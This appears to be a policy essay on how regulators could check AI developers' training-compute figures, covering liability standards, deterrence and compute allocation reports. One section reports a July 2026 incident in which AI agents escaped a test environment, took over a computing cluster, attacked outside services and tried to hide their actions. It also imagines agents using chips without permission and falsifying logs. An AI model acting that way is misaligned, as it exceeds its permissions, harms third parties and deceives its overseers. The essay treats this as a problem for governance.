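Under every standard, a penalty depends on the regulator discovering that the figure is wrong. In April 2026, Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had no independent technical check on developers' figures or on whether developers had disclosed every relevant training run. The review did not cover other countries. No law passed since appears to have added such checks, and Illinois's audits do not begin until 2028. For now, a regulator would have to rely on records companies keep for other purposes, people willing to talk, and outsiders' estimates.

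The table applies each source of evidence to the running example, in which the developer reported 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP and the true figure was 1.08 × 10^25.

| Evidence | What it could show | Do regulators use it to check compute reports? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider's bill | The chips performed at most 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP | No |
| Power meter | A large cluster was busy for about 31 days | No |
| Counters in the chips | About 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, after corrections | No |
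| Audit of the developer's records | 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, give or take about 5 per cent | Not yet |
| Whistleblower | Whether anyone knew the figure was wrong | Employees can report, but no case is known |
| Outside estimate | A range that may not contain the true figure | It has no formal role |

### Cloud, chip and power records

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) says cloud providers' billing records are very difficult for customers to alter. It proposes "compute accounting", in which the provider estimates a customer's total compute from the chips' speed, the rental time and utilisation. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that providers report such totals to the US government or accredited auditors twice a year, to enforce possible limits on how much compute foreign customers can buy.

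If the developer in the running example had rented its chips, the bill would show 10,000 chips rented for 750 hours. At full speed, they could have performed 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in that time. If this maximum were below the threshold, as it would be for a ten-day rental of the same chips, the regulator would know that the run was below it too. Because the maximum is above the threshold, the regulator also needs to know utilisation, which is not on the bill. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a default rate where the provider cannot measure utilisation, but a default of 33 per cent would reproduce the developer's own mistake.

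An upper limit is better evidence against overstatements. If the developer had reported 4 × 10^25 FLOP for this run, the bill alone would prove that the figure was too high.

The customer's bill also covers everything it did with the chips, including experiments and answering users. Software can sort this work into types by its patterns of power use and network traffic. Heim and colleagues cite a test in which such software distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95 per cent accuracy. However, researchers had mostly run those workloads themselves, under more uniform conditions than in a commercial data centre. Even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high if a provider has to report customers to a regulator based on the software's results.

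Many leading developers own their data centres or have exclusive partnerships with the companies that do, so their compute provider is not an independent source for checking their reports. Avellar and Grunewald rate audits of cloud providers as a novel method of medium effectiveness, based on their judgement rather than tests. American export rules did not directly regulate access to cloud computing as of July 2026.

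Counters inside the chips are more precise, but they also record operations that a developer may properly leave out, such as recomputation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a developer that properly declares 10^25 FLOP although its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. A regulator that compared the declaration with the raw chip records would wrongly accuse the developer of underreporting its compute by a third.

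Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest of the proposed metering methods if the company that controls the chips is uncooperative. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware made for verification. A second processor would track how much computation went into each intermediate result and attach a receipt that others could verify. Adding up the receipts, from the model's random starting parameters to its final ones, would give the total for that model instead of the whole cluster. Ansari says no working prototype exists and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment, or five and a half to eight years in total.

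Data centres already meter their electricity, and a long period of steady, heavy use suggests a large training run, though it could also come from a climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring raises false alarms. Power does not rise in proportion to the computation performed, so a meter probably could not distinguish 33 per cent utilisation from 40 per cent unless someone had calibrated it for the chips in use.

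### Independent audits

An auditor with access to the developer's files can calculate the total by both methods and check the token count against the training logs. Of the sources in the table, only an audit can establish which activities the developer included. Inspectors can count the chips at a data centre, but visits take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

California has started to regulate AI auditors but does not require anyone to hire one. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that require people who audit AI systems for compliance with state law to register from January 2029, avoid conflicts of interest and keep their reports for at least ten years (Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*). The governor then moved some of the deadlines up by about a year. On 18 November he released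 recommendations that would require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment (Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026)). In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin noted that none of this was law yet and that the legislature would return on 7 December.

Regulators may struggle to audit enough models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median estimate of 165. If developers filed 165 reports with one figure each and the regulator audited 16 at random, a wrong figure would have about a 10 per cent chance of being audited.

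If the regulator audited only the notifications it received, it would miss developers that wrongly believe they are below the EU threshold. To catch them, it would also have to examine companies that had filed nothing but had enough chips to cross the threshold.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal things that machine records do not contain, such as a warning that a manager ignored. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of checking compliance with AI rules. It rated whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, whereas the methods based on chips and sensors still needed research. But it was unclear how effective whistleblower programmes would be, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to the company. Employees can report only what they know or suspect, so they are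 more likely to expose deception than a mistake that nobody has noticed.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to give employees an anonymous channel for reporting violations and serious public dangers, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The law also prohibits retaliation, but only against employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who only keeps the training logs may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. A false compute figure also might not violate SB 53 unless the developer used it to describe its safety work or to avoid a duty.

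Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends EU whistleblower protections to people who report violations of the Act. The United States has no equivalent federal law specifically for AI workers. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that such a law could attract large majorities in both parties.

### Outside estimates

Epoch AI estimates training compute from public information. Its database covered over 3,700 models as of its November 2026 update (Epoch AI's *AI scaling*). If a developer does not disclose which chips it used, Epoch AI may infer them from the company and the year. It may also have to guess the number format and utilisation.

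These guesses can matter a great deal near a threshold. In a comparison of research and training compute, Epoch AI assumed utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training. That range would put the running example between 4.1 × 10^24 and 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is entirely below the EU threshold and excludes the true figure. The range of 30 to 50 per cent that Epoch AI gives elsewhere for large runs would include it. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the database gives 90 per cent confidence intervals for estimated values. Even if those intervals are well calibrated, about one true value in ten will lie outside them.

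Estimates of a company's total computing capacity are uncertain too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts Google DeepMind's capacity at the equivalent of about 1 million to 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. The range is wide because outsiders cannot see how Google divides its chips among its own research, cloud customers and other uses.

Outsiders disagree on whether any model has crossed California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first to cross it, in February 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that analysts thought a few models had done so. But Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says that no current model meets the threshold, which it puts several orders of magnitude above current training runs. Epoch AI's claim is better supported because it rests on a published database of individual models. Such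 an estimate is a good reason to ask a developer for its records, but it does not prove that the developer's figure is wrong.

### When a fine deters

Economists who study law enforcement, following Gary Becker's work in the 1960s, often assume that a company compares what it would gain from a violation with the fine it expects to pay. On that assumption, a fine deters a violation if:

chance of detection × fine > gain

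Suppose a developer could gain €20 million by understating its compute, mostly because it could release the model earlier. If the chance of detection is 10 per cent, the fine must exceed €200 million to deter the developer, or €180 million if detection also means that it loses the whole gain. If the chance of detection is 50 per cent and the developer keeps the gain, a fine above €40 million would be enough.

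A regulator can raise the chance of detection by combining sources of evidence. If an audit has a 30 per cent chance of catching the understatement and a whistleblower has an independent 10 per cent chance of exposing it, the combined chance is 1 − 0.7 × 0.9, or 37 per cent. The fine then has to exceed about €54 million.

If the chance of detection were 10 per cent, the AI Act's maximum fine would deter violations worth up to €30 million to a company with a turnover of €10 billion, but only up to €1.5 million to a company with a turnover below €500 million. At the same chance of detection, California's cap of $1 million per violation would deter only violations worth less than $100,000. If a developer saved $400,000 by skipping evaluations, a fine at the cap would deter it only if the chance of detection were above 40 per cent. A fine of twice the savings, like the one an American court imposed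 for water pollution, deters violations only if regulators catch more than half of them.

These numbers are hypothetical, because nobody knows how often a regulator would detect a wrong compute figure. The calculation leaves out other deterrents. A company caught lying may lose customers, and the manager responsible may lose their job. Deterrence also depends on how likely managers think detection is, which may differ from the real chance.

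The size of the fine needed depends on the liability standard, because proving a figure wrong does not always lead to a fine. The table assumes that the regulator has a 10 per cent chance of discovering the error and proves intent or recklessness in half of the cases it discovers. It also assumes that in one out of five cases under presumptive liability, a dishonest developer uses its records to convince the court that it was careful. The last column concerns the $50,000 check discussed in the argument for strict liability. That check cut the chance of an error from 10 per cent to 2 per cent.

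| Standard | Fine needed to deter a deception worth €20 million | Fine needed to make the $50,000 check worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | €200 million | $6.25 million |
| Presumptive liability | €250 million | $5 million |
| Intent-based liability | €400 million | No fine is high enough |

The fine needed to deter deception is lowest under strict liability, but a €200 million fine would also fall on developers that made honest mistakes. The fine must be higher under intent-based liability, but it is easier to justify because only developers that lied or were reckless would pay it.

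The fine needed to make the check worthwhile is slightly lower under presumptive liability than under strict liability. Under presumptive liability, a developer that can prove it paid for the check owes nothing if an error slips through, whereas under strict liability it could still owe a fine for the remaining 2 per cent. Under intent-based liability, a developer that suspects nothing faces no fine, so it has no fine to avoid by checking. California's cap of $1 million is too low to make the check worthwhile under any of the standards.

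### Lower penalties for developers that come forward

A developer that reports its own error saves the regulator the work of finding it. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell analysed this situation in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Suppose again that the fine is €200 million and the chance of detection is 10 per cent. A developer that stays silent will pay €20 million on average. If the law sets the fine for self-reported errors slightly below €20 million, the developer is better off reporting.

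Kaplow and Shavell showed that reducing the penalty for violators who report themselves need not weaken deterrence, because a company considering a violation still faces almost the same expected cost. The regulator spends less on investigations, and violators who report themselves pay a moderate penalty with certainty instead of risking a very large one.

The reduction has to be large when detection is unlikely. A 50 per cent discount would leave a fine of €100 million for coming forward, five times the €20 million expected cost of silence. The law also has to allow for the cost of correcting the figure. If a correction obliges the developer to pay €5 million for evaluations that it would otherwise pay for only if caught, the expected cost of silence is €20.5 million, and the penalty for coming forward must be below €15.5 million.

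The reduced penalty for developers who come forward should end when an investigation begins. Otherwise, they would wait until then to do so. Once the regulator has asked for the training logs, the chance of detection might be 90 per cent, and staying silent would cost a developer an average of €180 million, compared with €20 million for coming forward.

Letting developers correct their figures without a fine, as defenders of strict liability propose, can be too generous. A dishonest developer could understate its compute, release the model early and correct the figure before anyone investigated, keeping whatever it gained in the meantime. A better rule would charge the developer for that gain and waive the rest of the fine. If the developer in the running example saved €300,000 by starting its evaluations three months late, it would pay €300,000. Similarly, when a company discovers a violation,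 discloses it within 21 days and corrects it, the US Environmental Protection Agency can waive the punitive part of the penalty but still collect what the company saved.

Reducing penalties for developers that come forward matters most under strict liability. Under presumptive liability, only developers that were careless or cannot prove they took care need the reduction. Under intent-based liability, it would mainly encourage those that had lied or been reckless.

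Article 101 of the AI Act requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of an infringement when it sets a fine, but it sets no fixed reduction for developers that report their own errors. A developer therefore cannot calculate in advance whether reporting an error would cost it less than staying silent.

### Strict liability and internal checks

Kaplow and Shavell's model assumes that violators know what they have done. A developer that has made an honest mistake may not know about it, and strict liability can discourage the developer from looking for it. Jennifer Arlen's *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) identified this problem for companies that are strictly liable for their employees' crimes. Closer monitoring discourages employees from committing crimes, but it also produces evidence that helps the government convict the company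 of the crimes that still occur. If the second effect is stronger, the company is better off monitoring less.

Suppose a developer files ten compute figures, three of which will be wrong if nobody checks them. Each error has a 10 per cent chance of being detected, and the fine for each detected error is €10 million, so the developer expects to pay €3 million. Internal checks would prevent one of the errors, but the records of those checks would raise the chance of detecting each of the other two to 30 per cent. The developer would then expect to pay €6 million, even though it would make fewer errors.

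Raising the fine makes this worse. At €20 million per error, the developer would expect to pay €6 million without the checks and €12 million with them. The result depends on how many errors the checks prevent. If they prevented two instead of one, the developer would expect to pay €6 million either way, and if they prevented all three, it would owe nothing.

Arlen's argument best fits deliberate understatements by managers, because fear of detection can deter lying but not honest mistakes, such as an engineer misreading a datasheet. The problem of creating evidence is the same for lies and honest mistakes.

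One remedy Arlen considered is to bar the government from using a company's internal monitoring results against it. This would work poorly for compute reports because the developer's own calculations are often the best evidence of the true figure, and a regulator that could not use them would catch fewer errors. Combining strict liability with Kaplow and Shavell's reduced penalty would work better, since the developer could check its figures and correct any errors knowing what the penalty would be.

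Presumptive liability largely avoids the problem, because records of the checks also help the developer's defence. In the example, if the checks were reasonable and the developer corrected any errors it found, it would owe nothing for the two errors that remained. Under intent-based liability, a developer that checks its figures and corrects its errors avoids liability, but a developer that never checks also avoids it, unless the law adds a separate duty to measure compute.

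### Fines and over-reporting

Fines must be large when detection is unlikely, and large fines for understatement also encourage developers to overstate their compute. Suppose a developer's careful best estimate has a 5 per cent chance of being too low by more than the error margin. If the fine for understatement is €200 million and the chance of detection is 10 per cent, strict liability would cost the developer €1 million on average. A developer already well above the threshold can avoid that cost by adding a safety margin to its figure. To deter such overstatement, the fine for it would have to exceed €10 million at the same chance of detection.

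Arlen's argument implies that developers have even more reason to over-report, because exaggerating their compute can protect them without creating the records that better measurement would produce. Under presumptive or intent-based liability, a careful and honest developer expects to pay little or nothing for an accidental understatement, so it has much less reason to exaggerate.

Kaplow and Shavell's penalty reduction should cover corrections in both directions, but a regulator should ask for the training logs before it accepts a correction that takes a developer below a threshold. A developer has little reason to falsely raise its figure above a threshold, because it would take on new duties. One that lowers its figure from 1.2 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP would escape duties, and a cloud bill that gives only an upper limit could not confirm the new total.

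## Whether a mistake can be told from deception

A report of 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP looks the same whether an engineer misjudged the utilisation or a manager chose 33 per cent to stay below the EU threshold. That difference decides liability under an intent-based rule and may affect the fine under the other rules, so the regulator has to work out what people at the company knew.

### Inability and choice

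Governments face a similar problem when a state breaks a treaty. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued that states seldom do so on purpose. More often, they thought, the treaty is ambiguous, the state lacks the capacity to do what it promised, or the social and economic changes the treaty calls for take time. They compared these explanations to legal defences, which excuse an apparent breach only if the state acted in good faith.

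Each explanation could apply to a compute report. The definition may not cover restarts. A small developer that rents chips may have no access to their counters. A company that has just adopted reinforcement learning may need months to modify the software it built to log pre-training.

The claim that deliberate breaches are rare is harder to apply to AI developers. Chayes and Chayes considered states' overall level of compliance with treaties impossible to verify, and treated a tendency to comply as a useful assumption. One of their reasons was that states choose which treaties to join, so a treaty usually reflects its members' interests, but developers do not choose which statutes bind them. They also argued that large organisations follow rules by routine because reconsidering every decision takes time and effort, which fits companies better.

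A developer's claim that it could not measure its compute is fairly easy to test, because its engineers need much of the same information to schedule a training run and control its cost. If the developer in the running example told investors that it had achieved 40 per cent utilisation, it would struggle to convince the regulator that it could not measure utilisation. The regulator could also offer to install measuring software. A developer that could not measure its compute would have reason to accept, but one that refused might only be protecting trade secrets.

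Being unable to measure training compute does not excuse a developer under strict liability. Under intent-based liability it does, unless the developer was reckless. Under presumptive liability, a court would ask whether a careful company would have started such a large training run without a way to measure its compute. A developer that admitted the problem in its report would have a stronger defense than one that presented a guess as a measurement.

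### Messages, second figures and warnings

The best evidence of intent is often an internal message. In November 2005 Matthew Connolly, who supervised derivatives traders at Deutsche Bank, emailed a colleague who submitted the bank's figures for LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate calculated from banks' daily estimates of what it would cost them to borrow. Connolly's traders were due to receive payments tied to the rate on about $15 billion, and he wrote, "WE WOULD PREFER IT HIGHER". The colleague had expected to submit 4.29 per cent but submitted 4.295 instead. Nobody could have detected the motive from that number alone, but he replied to Connolly, "we went in 295 for u". According to the UK Supreme Court's *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025), the change raised the published rate from 4.29 to 4.29063 per cent.

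A manager at an AI developer might send a similar message, such as "We need this model under 10^25." Before training, this may be a lawful instruction to build a smaller model, but after training, only the reported compute figure can still be changed.

A developer can also have an innocent reason for keeping a second set of figures. The developer described earlier had a total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP under the Commission's rules and 1.4 × 10^25 when it counted the whole project. Both numbers could properly appear in its files, so the regulator should ask the developer to reconcile them before inferring deception. Two different totals for the same activities are much harder to explain, especially if the developer's engineers use the higher one while it reports the lower one to the regulator.

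The value of an ignored warning as evidence of deception depends on who received it and how specific it was. An automatic alert that appears on every training run is weak evidence, because staff learn to dismiss it. An email in which a named engineer corrects the token count is stronger evidence if the person who filed the report read and understood the email.

### How much a run of understatements proves

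An error that helps the developer is weak evidence of deception, because even an honest error must be either too high or too low. Several errors in the same direction are more suspicious. If honest errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, ten wrong figures can fall in 2^10, or 1,024, equally likely patterns. Nine figures are too low in ten of these patterns and all ten are too low in one, so the probability of nine or more understatements is 11 ÷ 1,024, or about 1.1 per cent. Few developers will soon have filed ten wrong figures that a regulator has checked, and with only three, the probability that all are too low is 1 ÷ 8, or 12.5 per cent.

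The 1.1 per cent is the chance that an honest developer would produce the pattern. The chance that a developer with the pattern is honest is a different figure, because it also depends on how common deception is. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 developers, 50 always understate their compute and 950 make only honest errors. The table shows how many of each would produce a suspicious pattern.

| Pattern | Share of honest errors that are understatements | Honest developers with the pattern | Deceivers with the pattern | Chance that a developer with the pattern is a deceiver |
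|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine or more understatements in ten | 50 per cent | 10 | 50 | 83 per cent |
| Nine or more understatements in ten | 70 per cent | 142 | 50 | 26 per cent |
| Three understatements in three | 50 per cent | 119 | 50 | 30 per cent |
| Three understatements in three | 70 per cent | 326 | 50 | 13 per cent |

The rows with 70 per cent may be more realistic, because many honest mistakes leave something out, such as synthetic data, a late training stage or three days of logs, and so lower the total. Errors may also not be independent, since a developer that copies the same wrong 33 per cent figure into ten reports has made only one mistake.

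Even the 83 per cent depends on the guess that 50 developers in 1,000 are deceivers. If there were only 10, it would fall to about 48 per cent. A regulator with no evidence but this pattern would lose a criminal case. In most civil cases it would have to show only that its claim is more likely than not to be true, so the result could depend on how many developers are deceivers, which nobody knows.

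A better test compares a developer's errors for models near a threshold with its errors for other models. Forgetting to count synthetic data would lower the totals for all its models, whereas a manager trying to avoid extra duties has reason to understate only those near a threshold. But this test needs many reports too. Suppose a developer files ten inaccurate reports, of which seven are understatements and four concern models near a threshold. If the threshold had no influence, all four would still be understatements about 17 per cent of the time. Such patterns are a sensible way to choose which developers to audit, but only a large number of reports could come close to proving intent.

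### Rules with more than one reading

A dishonest developer can always claim that it read an ambiguous rule in the way that suited it. American courts considered this excuse in a case about drug prices. The public health programmes Medicare and Medicaid often pay pharmacies no more than their "usual and customary" price for a drug. The pharmacy chains SuperValu and Safeway offered customers discounts for years but reported their higher retail prices. The plaintiffs sued under the False Claims Act, which penalises anyone who "knowingly" submits a false claim to the government.

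A federal appeals court ruled for the companies, reasoning that "usual and customary" could reasonably be read to mean the retail price, even if the companies had not read it that way themselves. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected this reasoning in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023). The test is what the company believed when it submitted the claim, whatever excuse its lawyers find later. There was evidence that the companies had received notices explaining that the phrase meant their discounted prices, had understood the notices, and had then tried to hide those prices. The Court sent the cases back without deciding whether the companies were liable.

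Suppose two developers each leave out three days of training that they lost in a restart. One developer's lawyer concludes that the rule does not cover lost days. The other's lawyer concludes that it does, but a manager tells the engineers to leave them out anyway. If a court later decides that lost days count, both figures are wrong. Under strict liability, both developers are liable if the error exceeds the margin. Under an intent-based rule that followed *SuperValu*, only the second would be liable. Under presumptive liability, the first could use its lawyer's advice as evidence of care, while the second would have to explain why it ignored its lawyer's advice.

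If the court decides that lost days do not count, the second developer is not liable under any of the three standards, because its manager meant to deceive the regulator but happened to report the right number. The False Claims Act likewise requires proof that the claim was false, as well as proof of what the company believed.

Developers can also use an ambiguous rule to find out how much a regulator will accept. Chayes and Chayes describe a possible Cold War example. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required the Soviet Union to place certain radars "on the periphery of the national territory". The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and the United States did not react. When the Soviet Union then built another about 700 kilometres from the border, some observers thought the earlier American silence had contributed to the decision. A developer that leaves out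 three lost days without hearing an objection may leave out twelve next time. It may also come to believe sincerely that the regulator agrees, which would make intent harder to prove. A regulator can prevent this by publishing an answer as soon as it notices the gap.

### Figures that are matters of opinion

The LIBOR cases raised a harder problem, because there was often no true figure to compare a bank's submission with. Each bank had to state the rate at which it could borrow if it asked for and accepted offers just before 11 a.m., though it usually had not asked for any. The person making the submission might honestly have thought that the rate lay somewhere between 2.50 and 2.53 per cent but still had to submit one number.

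US prosecutors charged Connolly and another Deutsche Bank employee, Gavin Black, with fraud, and a jury convicted them. In *United States v. Connolly* (2022), a federal appeals court reversed the convictions because the government had not proved that any submission was false. The government had produced no evidence that Deutsche Bank could not have borrowed at the rates it submitted. If the bank could have borrowed at a submitted rate, the court held, the submission was true whatever the motive. NYU's *Second Circuit Reverses LIBOR Convictions* notes that prosecutors had earlier used the same theory, among others, to obtain $775 million in criminal penalties from the bank.

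English courts convicted Tom Hayes, a trader, of conspiring to manipulate the LIBOR interest rate, and Carlo Palombo of doing the same with EURIBOR, a similar rate for the euro. Hayes admitted asking for rates that would help his trades but said he only wanted numbers from within the honest range. The judge at his trial told the jury that, as a matter of law, a submission that took any account of trading advantage could not be genuine. The UK Supreme Court quashed both convictions in July 2025 because this instruction was wrong. The jury, not the judge, should have decided as a question of fact whether a rate was the submitter's genuine opinion, and could have treated a trading motive as evidence that it was not.

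The court said there was ample evidence on which a properly instructed jury could have convicted the two men, and it did not find either of them innocent. The Serious Fraud Office, which prosecuted them, decided not to seek a retrial (*Response to Supreme Court judgment*, 2025). It later concluded that the same problem could affect five other people's convictions.

The UK Supreme Court also criticised the American approach. A bank can always borrow at more than the market rate, so on a literal reading of *Connolly* no inflated submission could be false. Under English law, a person who submits a rate is stating an opinion, and the statement is false if the person does not hold that opinion.

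Unlike a LIBOR submission, a completed training run has a true total, provided that the rule defines what to count. But until somebody measures utilisation, the developer is choosing from a range, as a LIBOR submitter does. Suppose a manager thinks utilisation was between 30 and 50 per cent, which puts the total between 8.1 × 10^24 and 1.35 × 10^25 FLOP, and chooses 33 per cent because it keeps the model below the threshold. If the law treated the report as an opinion, a court that followed *Connolly* might find nothing false in it, since 33 per cent is a possible value. An English court would ask whether the manager really believed the reported total. The manager lied if they thought 45 per cent was the most likely value, but might not have if they honestly considered every value in the range equally likely, even though the choice was self-serving.

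Lawmakers can avoid much of this difficulty by telling developers how to choose a figure from a range. If the rule required the middle of the range, the manager would have had to use 40 per cent, and choosing 33 per cent would have broken the rule whatever the manager believed. Strict liability makes belief irrelevant for completed runs. Under presumptive liability, the developer would have to justify choosing 33 per cent, and could not do so by saying that it wanted to stay below the threshold.

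### Knowledge divided among employees

In the earlier example of uncounted synthetic data, the engineers knew the amount and the lawyers knew that it counted. A court that added their knowledge together could find that the company knew its figure was wrong. This would discourage companies from keeping departments apart, but it would also treat a statement as deception even though every employee believed it. The company's fault was failing to make the two groups talk, which is closer to negligence.

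The only person who knows that a report is false may also have no say over it. Suppose an engineer secretly removes a data source from the token log so that the company can release its model on time, and the executive who signs the report suspects nothing. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) explains that the United States and England treat such cases differently. American law generally holds a company responsible for what employees do within the scope of their jobs and for its benefit, so the engineer's deception could count as the company's. The test in English law is whether the person was a senior manager acting within their authority, and an ordinary engineer is not a senior manager.

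The UK has partly closed this gap for large organisations. An organisation is guilty of failing to prevent fraud if an employee or other associate commits fraud to benefit it, unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Slabe approves of this burden of proof because "the onus sits where the evidence sits, with the company". A compute law could adopt the same rule for false reports. This would combine two of the standards, since the regulator would have to prove that somebody lied and the company would then have to prove that it took reasonable care.

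Such a rule would cover the engineer who altered the log but not the synthetic data case, in which nobody lied. Presumptive liability would cover both. The developer would have to show, for instance, that its engineers and lawyers had reviewed the total together and that somebody had compared the token log with the list of data sources. Strict liability would also cover both, without inquiry into who knew what.

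### Compute that AI agents use without permission

A figure can also be wrong because of something no person did. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. IFP, an American think tank, says they took over an OpenAI computing cluster and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The law firm Holland & Knight says there were about 1,200 agents, roughly 95 per cent of them running an internal research model, and that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board.

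Neither account describes the agents as training a model, and under the Commission's guidelines a test counts towards training compute only if it improves the model. The incident therefore may not have affected any compute figure. But agents that can take over a cluster could also use it for work that does count.

Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train a model and tells its agents to improve the training data. Without asking anyone, the agents use 4,000 idle chips for ten days to generate more data, which goes into the training set. If these chips are as fast and as well used as those in the running example, they add about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The correct total is 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, because under the Commission's general rule, compute counts if it contributed to the model's capabilities, regardless of who approved it. The developer, unaware of the extra work, reports 9 × 10^24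 FLOP.

Unauthorised use could also make a figure too high. If agents ran their own tasks on chips the developer had assigned to training, the hardware method would count those operations as training. An agent might also falsify the logs. Slabe says the agents in the July incident tried to hide what they had done.

The table shows how the standards would treat the report of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, assuming a 10 per cent error margin.

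| What happened at the developer | Strict liability | Presumptive liability | Intent-based liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff compared chip use with approved jobs every week, but the agents had falsified the logs | Liable | Probably not liable | Not liable |
| Nobody compared chip use with approved jobs | Liable | Liable | Not liable |
| An engineer warned that 960,000 chip-hours were unexplained and might be training, and the manager understood but filed the report anyway | Liable | Liable | Liable |

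Presumptive liability gives the most sensible results here because it depends on whether the developer supervised its chips. Since July 2026, it has been much harder for a developer to argue that nobody expected agents to use chips without permission.

Liability that depends on intent has a gap because, as Slabe points out, an AI system is not a legal person and cannot have the guilty mind that such liability requires. He discusses Mihailis Diamantis's proposal to treat an AI system's conduct as that of the company that controls and benefits from it. Courts would infer the company's state of mind from patterns of harmful behaviour. Applied to compute reports, this could make a developer liable for deception if its agents repeatedly falsified logs. Slabe objects that such a pattern may be hard to prove and that liability would not depend on how careful the company was. For serious harm caused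 by AI, he would instead make companies criminally liable unless they prove they took reasonable precautions. He accepts that regulatory law may impose strict liability for simpler failures, such as missing a reporting deadline.

If the developer discovers the agents' extra 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP a month after filing, its original report was still an honest mistake, because the test in *SuperValu* is what a company believed when it submitted the claim. An intent-based law would therefore need a separate duty to correct a figure. A manager who knew about the agents' work and left the old figure in place would then have knowingly broken the law.

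## When the reported figure depends on what the compute was for

The developer in the running example trained its model in 31 days on 10,000 chips. A regulator that knows this can infer that the developer could train another model of the same size next month. The regulator can't tell whether the developer will do so, use the chips to serve customers, or run hundreds of small experiments to find better training methods. Those experiments may contribute the most to the developer's next model, but the European Commission's guidelines don't require the developer to count them towards any model's training compute.

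This information would be in a compute allocation report, where a developer states how it divided its computing capacity among purposes such as research and serving customers. No law in the EU, California, New York or Illinois appears to require such a report.

Interest in these reports grew in 2026 with the debate about "pacing", or deliberately slowing the development of more capable AI. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI research. The think tank IFP proposes defining pacing as moving compute and staff from research that has crossed a risk threshold to serving customers, building applications or improving safety. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats limits on inputs, such as compute, as the most representative pacing proposal so far. Enforcing a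 limit on research compute would require more information than the compute totals for finished models.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that even a rule that only delayed large training runs would need allocation reports, since a company could otherwise carry out the forbidden run on unmonitored chips. He also thinks that delaying runs without slowing research would let unused improvements pile up, so the next approved run could bring a sudden jump in capability.

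*Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) argues that risk depends on how people use a model, much as small cars driven at 90 miles per hour by inexperienced teenagers are more dangerous than large trucks driven carefully at 10. Compute allocation reports do not answer this complaint about compute totals, because they cover only what the developer did with its chips and not what customers did with the model.

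### Dean and Larsen's scheme

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) set out a scheme for such reports in November. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development and favours slowing it, also published the scheme on its blog. Lifland's article appeared on the same blog, so the agreement between the two pieces is not independent support.

The company starts by logging every job on its chips. Each entry records the GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour), the type of chip, the time and the user. For research jobs, the log also includes the code, the datasets and links to any further jobs or AI agents the job started. For customers' requests, it includes the model, the number of tokens and whether the exchange is used in training. The company also keeps transcripts, unless it has promised the customer not to retain data.

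Next, the company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as Nvidia H100 hours. AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capabilities work, which makes models more capable, and everything else. Capabilities work includes running experiments to improve algorithms, generating or filtering training data, training stronger models, and using existing models to help with any of these. The company also estimates how much of its compute was idle, for example because of downtime or new racks that were not yet running.

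The table gives Dean and Larsen's two illustrative splits of compute, one for a company under no limit and one for a company that has moved compute away from capabilities research.

| Use of compute | No limit | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64 per cent | 19 per cent |
| Serving customers | 19 per cent | 51 per cent |
| Serving customers, where the exchanges feed into training | 2 per cent | 1 per cent |
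| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4 per cent | 11 per cent |
| Other research, such as safety | 4 per cent | 11 per cent |
| Idle | 7 per cent | 7 per cent |

Dean and Larsen add the exchanges that feed into training to capabilities research, which brings the capabilities share to 66 per cent in the first split and 20 per cent in the second. A correct label can therefore become wrong later. A company might answer customers in March with no plan to train on the conversations, then decide in June to do so. Its March report was accurate when filed, so a reporting law would have to specify whether the company must amend it.

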